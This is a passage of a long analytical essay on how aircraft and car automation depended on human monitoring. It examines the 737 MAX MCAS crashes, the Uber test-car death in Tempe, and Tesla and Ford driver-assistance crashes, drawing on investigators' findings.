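Flight recorders captured how three crews reacted to false angle-of-attack readings. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta as flight 043. An engineer had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
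|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 21° higher | About 21° higher | About 59° higher |
| Main alerts | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, a control-feel warning light | The same | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, a general caution alert |
| First reaction to MCAS | Pulled on the column within 2–3 seconds | Pulled within 2 seconds, trimmed after about 10 | Trimmed about 3 seconds after a 9-second activation, but only partly undid it |
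| Use of cutout switches | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never | After the second activation, but apparently reversed later |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

On flight 043 the stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose display was correct. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, warned them that the aircraft was diving. When the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, the captain noticed the stabilizer moving by itself and used the cutout switches. He later turned the trim back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the trim off again for the rest of the flight.

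He then wrote up the disagreeing instruments but left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta followed a troubleshooting procedure that could not have found a misaligned sensor. As at Davis-Besse, one crew survived the fault and the next crew did not learn of it, although here the two events were only a night apart.

About a minute after take-off, the captain of flight 610 asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not perform them. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew lowered the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though they had no way to know this. The first officer spent much of the next two minutes looking for the airspeed checklist. The crew then retracted the flaps again, and MCAS resumed.

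Over the next five minutes, KNKT records 21 activations, and a pilot countered each one with trim. The first officer could not finish the checklist he was reading because one step required a stable, trimmed aircraft. The checklist also treated an airspeed reading as unreliable when it was more than 20 knots off, but the two readings differed by only about 15 knots. After the crew reported a flight control problem, controllers gave them eight headings to fly, partly because the crew had not declared an emergency. Pilots who later re-flew the accident in Boeing's simulator said the radio calls added greatly to their workload.

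The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the minute after the first officer took over, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. At one point he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, beyond the 75-pound limit, and the aircraft was still descending.

The Ethiopian crew had an advantage because the Lion Air crash had already prompted new guidance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's written instructions for countering unwanted stabilizer trim, though not formal training. The FAA's version told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and apparently flipped them after the second MCAS activation.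 But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back, and they found that the manual trim did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which would have required the switches to be back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed down again and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

### How the assumptions held up

On both Lion Air flights, a pilot pulled on the column within about three seconds, as Boeing had expected. KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to the heavy column rather than to MCAS itself. Both crews would have passed a test that scored only this first pull, even though one took nearly four minutes to recognise a runaway stabilizer and the other never did.

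When MCAS misfired, the result did not look much like the runaway stabilizer that Boeing expected pilots to recognise. In a typical runaway, the stabilizer moves continuously. MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, and waited five seconds before starting again. The trim wheel makes a noise as it spins, but the stick shaker may have drowned it out. On the Lion Air flights, the first alerts were about airspeed and altitude, so both crews turned to the airspeed procedure.

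Boeing had certified the MAX with a message telling pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error soon after the MAX entered service, decided it was not a safety problem and scheduled the fix for the next software update. The message might not have told the pilots to use the cutout switches, but the flight 043 captain would probably have reported it, and the repair procedure for that message included a check of the sensor values.

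The assumption that pilots would re-trim promptly failed most clearly. The Lion Air 610 captain often trimmed enough to keep control, so the task was physically possible. His first officer did not, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain only partly undid the first MCAS activation. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did carry out the central step of the memorised procedure, but by then the aircraft was too far out of trim for that step to solve the problem.

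The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It saw a similarity to Air France 447, whose crew also faced a series of failure messages that did not lead them to the right procedure. KNKT concluded that the assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted by World of Aviation. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House committee's staff considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft to be evidence that the rules were inadequate.

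### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), published in December, found that repeated MCAS inputs had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the bureau blamed only Boeing and drew harsh criticism from French and American investigators. The bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It argued that "appropriate crew management of the event", using the procedures of the time, would have let the pilots recover. The NTSB (2023), which had already complained that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance, raised further objections in January.

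The American objection has some merit. This crew had received instructions about the fault, knew which switches to use and appear to have turned the trim back on against those instructions. If they had trimmed the aircraft fully before using the cutout switches, they would not have needed to keep pulling so hard. The aircraft may have been "unrecoverable" in the last seconds of the flight, but it is doubtful that it was in the first few minutes.

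KNKT's investigation of the Lion Air crash criticised both pilots at length without excusing the design. According to his training records, the first officer had trouble handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist. The captain did not divide up the work clearly or explain the trim problem when he handed over control. KNKT also thought it "highly unusual" that the flight 043 crew had carried on to Jakarta. Its investigators still concluded that the assumptions about how pilots would react were wrong. Designers cannot choose the crew, and the pilots in the crash held valid licences and had passed their most recent checks.

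The NTSB's 2019 criticism of Boeing and its later comments on the Ethiopian crew can both be right. The NTSB explained at the time that its 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report examined whether Boeing had good reason to count on a particular reaction, whereas the later comments were about whether the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft. Showing that a crew could have recovered does not show that crews would recover almost every time, which is what a safety argument needs.

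A rough calculation suggests that crews had to deal successfully with at least 99 of every 100 MCAS misfires to keep the resulting losses to one in a billion flight hours, the allowance for a catastrophic failure condition. This assumes that a false reading occurs once in 10 million flight hours, as the earlier 737 record suggests, and that a misfire destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to deal with it. Two of the three crews that faced a misfire lost their aircraft. If the true failure rate were one in 100, the chance of at least two losses in three misfires would be about 3 in 10,000.

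The three flights are not a fair sample. Investigators learned about flight 043 only because the same aircraft crashed the next day, and other crews might have dealt with a misfire without anyone recognising it. There were probably few such cases, though. KNKT estimated that the whole MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash, and at the earlier rate one would expect far fewer than one sensor failure in that many hours.

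The American comments therefore weaken the claim that the Ethiopian crew had no chance, but do little to support Boeing's assumptions. They also identify a gap in the information needed to improve on those assumptions. Designers would need to know why a crew that had found the right switches apparently turned them back on, and whether the failed manual trim, the heavy column or the written instructions led them to do it.

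## The Uber test car and its safety driver

Uber could watch its safety drivers at work, because a camera in each of its self-driving test cars filmed the person in the driver's seat. Boeing could not watch airline pilots deal with a misfiring MCAS before the first 737 MAX crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision. Phone records in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) show that she was streaming a television show.

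The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own radar, cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) and driving software. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, at which it would not need a human ready to take over. During testing, the software did all the driving on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped in advance, while the safety driver watched for mistakes.

### The last six seconds

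The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class usually implied a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along it. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

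| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Action by the car or driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
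| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognises an emergency and delays braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
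| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The sensors had tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software waited a second while it rechecked the hazard. The driver could take over during that second, but no sound prompted her to do so. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. If it could not, the car would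 sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

At Tempe the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

### What an attentive driver could have done

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, as Herzberg was entering the lane to the car's left. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that hard braking about two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

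Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in dark clothes with a bicycle, and reported seeing her from 637 feet away. The test is good evidence about the lighting, but it only weakly indicates when a driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer was travelling at 5 mph and knew to look for someone. The NTSB's estimate is more persuasive because it uses the recorded positions of the car and Herzberg.

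The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By the same estimate, that was too late to expect a driver to stop the car, even with an immediate alert. Uber's plan therefore required the driver to notice the hazard without help, before the software recognised the emergency.

### How one driver came to carry so much

The XC90 had a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and braked if the driver did not. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them without any action by the driver, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors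 and had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash on a closed course, the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's own emergency braking was a poor replacement. Even without the one-second delay, braking that built up at the permitted rate would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

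Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and logged the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave that job to the driver as well. It called this an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Logging an event took only one or two touches, but the driver had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed a colleague who might have shouted a warning or objected to the driver using a phone.

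Each change had a reason, and the concern about false alarms was serious. But Uber relied on the same driver to make up for all three. In fault-tree terms, the losses were not independent, because a driver who looked down for five seconds could not make up for any of them during that time.

None of this broke a federal vehicle standard, since those standards did not require automatic braking. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside. The governor's order of 1 March 2018 required a written statement about basic safety conditions, but only from companies whose test cars had nobody inside. In effect, the state also relied on the safety driver, without asking how the company would keep that person attentive.

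### What Uber expected and how it checked

Uber told its safety drivers to watch both the road and the software, to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. They could drive for up to ten hours but had to take a break after at most four and a half. Vehicle automation investigators called the driver the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

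Uber had done little analysis of this role. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* records that the group had a technical system safety team but no formal safety plan and no operational safety division. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Uber assumed that an attentive driver would recognise a hazard in time, which may well be true, but gave little thought to how often the driver would be attentive.

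The training was fairly thorough. It lasted three weeks and included exercises on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Uber was preparing its drivers for a hazard that its software could not properly anticipate. But trainees on a test track expect something to happen, and the job was mostly uneventful, so automation complacency was foreseeable. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

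The camera recording from that night shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who watched almost any few minutes of the recording would probably have seen the problem. But the recording covers only one trip, so it doesn't show how she usually drove.

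Uber said that managers spot-checked the videos at random, but it could not document how often. It also said that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its written policy called for dismissal. Uber therefore had repeated evidence of phone use before the crash, but we can't calculate the rate of violations without knowing how many recordings the managers watched.

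The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez in her nine months on the job, and her colleagues had never reported her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber encouraged its drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules. Such reports usually prompted Uber's video checks, but Uber weakened them by having drivers work alone, since there was then rarely a colleague in the car to see a violation. For the last quarter of 2017, Uber gave Vasquez an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

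### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department by overseeing testing insufficiently.

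The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

More than eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's oversight, prosecutors had decided that the company was not criminally liable. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also thought that the video of the collision probably misrepresented what had happened, and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen.

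With Uber cleared, Maricopa County took the case back. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable". Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how far the design of her job excused her. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

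*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. It classifies the car as Level 3, which would help her, because a Level 3 driver may stop watching until the car alerts them to take over, and this car alerted her far too late. But Uber had told its drivers to watch continuously, whatever level it hoped to reach. An attentive driver would also have had a few seconds to respond, so she did not need to react instantly.

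Green makes a better objection in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that it makes little sense for the NTSB to name Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor when the board's own analysis shows an inevitable loss of vigilance after 72 routine trips around the loop. He is right that the analysis points strongly towards the company. But the NTSB did not measure how other drivers behaved on the same loop, so "inevitable" is too strong. Vasquez's account was also streaming from 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift that night. The earlier trips may explain why streaming seemed safe to her, but she chose to do it and knew that Uber prohibited it.

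Vasquez's guilt does little to clear Uber. If the company had dismissed her a week earlier, another of its 254 drivers in Tempe could have been alone in the same car, with the same software and the Volvo's automatic emergency braking still disabled. Herzberg's life would have depended on whether that driver was watching the road during a period of about two seconds. Prosecuting one driver did not change those conditions, although it may have made other drivers more careful.

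### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after reversing most of the decisions that had made safety depend so heavily on one driver.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Braking in an emergency | Delayed for one second, and gentle if a collision was unavoidable | Immediate, even if it would only soften the impact |
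| Permitted build-up of braking | 5 metres per second cubed | 20 metres per second cubed |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber solved the radar conflict by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. Both fixes were in place nine months after the crash, so the technical obstacles had not been very large. The revised software also stored an object's earlier positions and allowed for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of how well it would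 handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew which case they had to fix.

The lower speed may have helped as much as any of the new software, since it cuts the braking distance by more than two-thirds. A driver can miss a hazard before the "several seconds" that trigger the chime have passed. On the night of the crash, the chime might have sounded too late during Vasquez's final five-second glance, but it would almost certainly have sounded during earlier glances, and a supervisor would have received a report each time.

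In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its reformed self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

### Supervision of test drivers since Tempe

The NTSB wanted government agencies to check companies' plans for keeping test drivers attentive. It recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and that Arizona require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers. In 2019, California required a permit and special training for test drivers. Pennsylvania asked for a second person in the car above 25 mph, or enhanced training for a driver working alone, but its permit was voluntary. Arizona had still added no requirements for cars with a driver inside, so another company could have tested there as Uber had.

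By 2025 some companies had moved the human monitor out of the driver's seat or out of the car altogether. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 in taxis with no one in the driver's seat, it put an employee in the front passenger seat who could watch the road, as Vasquez was meant to, but could not reach the brake pedal. Tesla reported several crashes of these cars to NHTSA that year but withheld its descriptions of them from the public, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the monitors had noticed the hazards or tried to act.

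Waymo, which already ran taxis with no employee on board, used remote staff to advise the car when its software sent a request for help. With this arrangement, nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours, but the software must detect when help is needed, and Uber's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

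## Driver supervision in Tesla and Ford crashes

Uber trained its safety drivers for three weeks, paid them to watch the road and filmed them at work. Private owners who switch on Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise take on much the same task with no such training or oversight. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Car makers use driver monitoring systems, which are sensors and software that estimate whether a driver is attentive and issue warnings. Tesla began by sensing hands on the steering wheel, and Ford added a camera that follows the driver's eyes. Drivers of both makes have still hit large obstacles without braking.

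### Hands on the wheel

Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or following distance, with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, explains that in 2018 Autosteer checked for a driver by sensing torque, the slight turning force that a hand exerts on the wheel. If it detected none for a certain time, a white light flashed on the instrument panel. A chime followed 15 seconds later, and a second chime 10 seconds after that. If the driver did nothing for another five seconds, the car turned on its hazard lights and stopped in its lane.

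The wait before the first flash depended on the speed, the road and the traffic. It was three minutes for a car following another on a divided highway at more than 45 mph. A car doing 65 mph covers more than three miles in that time.

Torque is also a poor measure of attention. Hands can rest on the wheel without turning it enough to register, so an attentive driver may get a warning. A driver reading a phone could nudge the wheel or press one of its buttons, and Autosteer would count either as engagement and restart the timer.

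### Four crashes on Autopilot

In Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a semitrailer that was turning across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car showed seven visual warnings, and six were followed by a chime. Each time, the driver touched the wheel for a few seconds and then let go. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

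On 22 January 2018, another Model S was driving on Autopilot in Culver City, California, when the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph, but nobody was hurt. Autopilot had reminded the driver several times earlier in the trip to hold the wheel, but had detected no hands on it for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The NTSB again cited inattention, overreliance and a design that permitted both, and noted that the driver had ignored Tesla's guidance.

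In the Mountain View crash on 23 March 2018, a software engineer was commuting in a Model X. About six seconds before impact, Autosteer steered the car left into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The collision warning and automatic braking did not react, because Tesla had not designed them to detect that kind of object.

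The driver did not brake or steer, and he died in hospital. A game was open on his phone. During the last 19 minutes on Autopilot, he had received two visual warnings, one of which was followed by a chime. When the car left its lane, six seconds before the crash, the torque sensor had only just stopped detecting his hands, so the next warning was not due for about three minutes.

Four days before the crash, the driver told a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show that Autosteer pulled left at what appears to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds, so he caught the fault at least twice before he missed it. Anyone who had assessed him on 19 March would have recorded a prompt and correct response, even though his phone logs show that he played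 games during his commute that day and every other day that week.

The NTSB named Autopilot's steering error and the driver's lack of response as the probable cause, and said ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed. It called steering-wheel torque "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". Another car had crushed the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the NTSB found that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired it. Tesla later shortened the wait before hands-off warnings.

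A shorter wait would not have helped in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The driver of a Model 3 died when the car hit a semitrailer crossing the highway, much as in Williston. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the car sensed no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds, which was too short a time for any warning.

Tesla's instructions said that Autosteer was for highways without cross-traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car could detect lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict the system to the roads it was designed for. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. In effect, Tesla was relying on drivers to judge the road as well as to pay attention. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot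 and NHTSA's failure to check that manufacturers were setting such limits both contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

### The recall and NHTSA's doubts

Unlike the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, NHTSA can order a recall. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the wide freedom Autopilot gave them.

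These crashes are good evidence that the problem went beyond a few reckless owners, but they can't show how often drivers failed to respond, because NHTSA had no comparable record of the hazards that drivers noticed in time.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer on unsuitable roads, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

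When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That count is weak evidence without the miles driven and the crash rate before the recall. The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. This concern is more persuasive, because the drivers who most need supervision may well be the ones who turn it down.

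### Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights but is still a Level 2 system. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes two NHTSA investigations of the system. The first, opened in October 2024 after four collisions in poor visibility, covered about 2.4 million cars. The second, opened a year later, covered 2.88 million cars and concerned 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

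By 2026 NHTSA had begun an engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving, the more detailed stage of an investigation that can lead to a recall. When the car fails to stop at a red light, a supervising driver has difficulty correcting it in time. A driver who has seen the car stop at hundreds of red lights has little reason to brake early at the next one, and by the time the car is clearly not slowing, it may be too late to stop.

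The NTSB is also investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. According to its preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving on a residential road with a 30 mph limit. Before the crash, the driver fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system. The car went straight through a junction where it had to turn right and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The recorded data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to count the crash as a failure of supervision or of the software.

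### What juries decided

A similar crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. A Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

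Two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, one of them over a fatal crash. In April 2024 the company settled with the family of the Mountain View driver just before trial. The facts of these cases differ too much to show a trend, but the Miami verdict shows that a manufacturer can tell drivers they are responsible and still be held partly liable when a driver stops watching.

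### Tesla's defence and its safety figures

Tesla argues that it tells drivers plainly what they must do. The owner's manual for the car in the Mountain View crash contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and the car displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel each time the driver switched the system on. Tesla said it labelled Autosteer a "Beta" feature to encourage vigilance. The Mountain View driver evidently understood the risk, since he had complained about it to a friend, but he still did not keep watching the road.

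Tesla also reported one crash per 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot in use in the second quarter of 2025, compared with one per 963,000 miles when it was not in use. It put the national average at one per 702,000 miles.

The comparison with the national average is weak. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national figure covers all crashes reported to the police. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

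The comparison between Teslas is fairer, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. As an invented example, suppose city streets have four times as many crashes per mile as motorways. If drivers used Autopilot only on motorways, and three-quarters of the miles without Autopilot were in cities, Teslas would crash 3.25 times as often per mile without Autopilot as with it, even if Autopilot had no effect on safety.

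Tesla's figures support the claim that serious crashes on Autopilot are rare per mile, but they give less support to the claim that Autopilot prevents crashes. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The study did not include Teslas, so it cannot refute Tesla's figures, but it controlled for differences that Tesla did not.

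Crash rates also describe the car and driver together. They exclude corrections like the two the Mountain View driver made, so they are not enough to calculate how often Autopilot went wrong or what share of its errors drivers caught.

### A camera that follows the eyes

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and then slows down. The NTSB considered camera monitoring an improvement on sensing steering-wheel torque alone, and two American testing organisations rated BlueCruise well against its rivals.

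Ford's design needed an attentive driver, especially at high speed. On a fast road at night, the driver was the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Like Uber, Ford was worried about false alarms, because the sensors could mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking stayed on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current technology to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

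In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped cars at night, killing three people. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes.

### San Antonio and the warning timer

On 24 February 2024 one of the Fords, travelling at about 75 mph, struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

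The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second.

Ford's system reset its five-second timer whenever it detected as little as 0.2 seconds of forward gaze. It gave no warning during those five seconds and rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, while watching the road only about 4% of the time.

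The car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. By the second warning, the Honda was in view nearly 900 feet ahead, and he still had time to stop. He presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but he soon went back to looking at the screen. In this crash, the timing of the warning was less of a problem than how little he had to do to clear it.

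The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so he was probably familiar with BlueCruise. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, and the car's monitoring system had also classified him as attentive.

### Philadelphia and the phone in front of the road

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, the second Ford was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. It hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford's monitor had given one warning, 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded the Ford driver's gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

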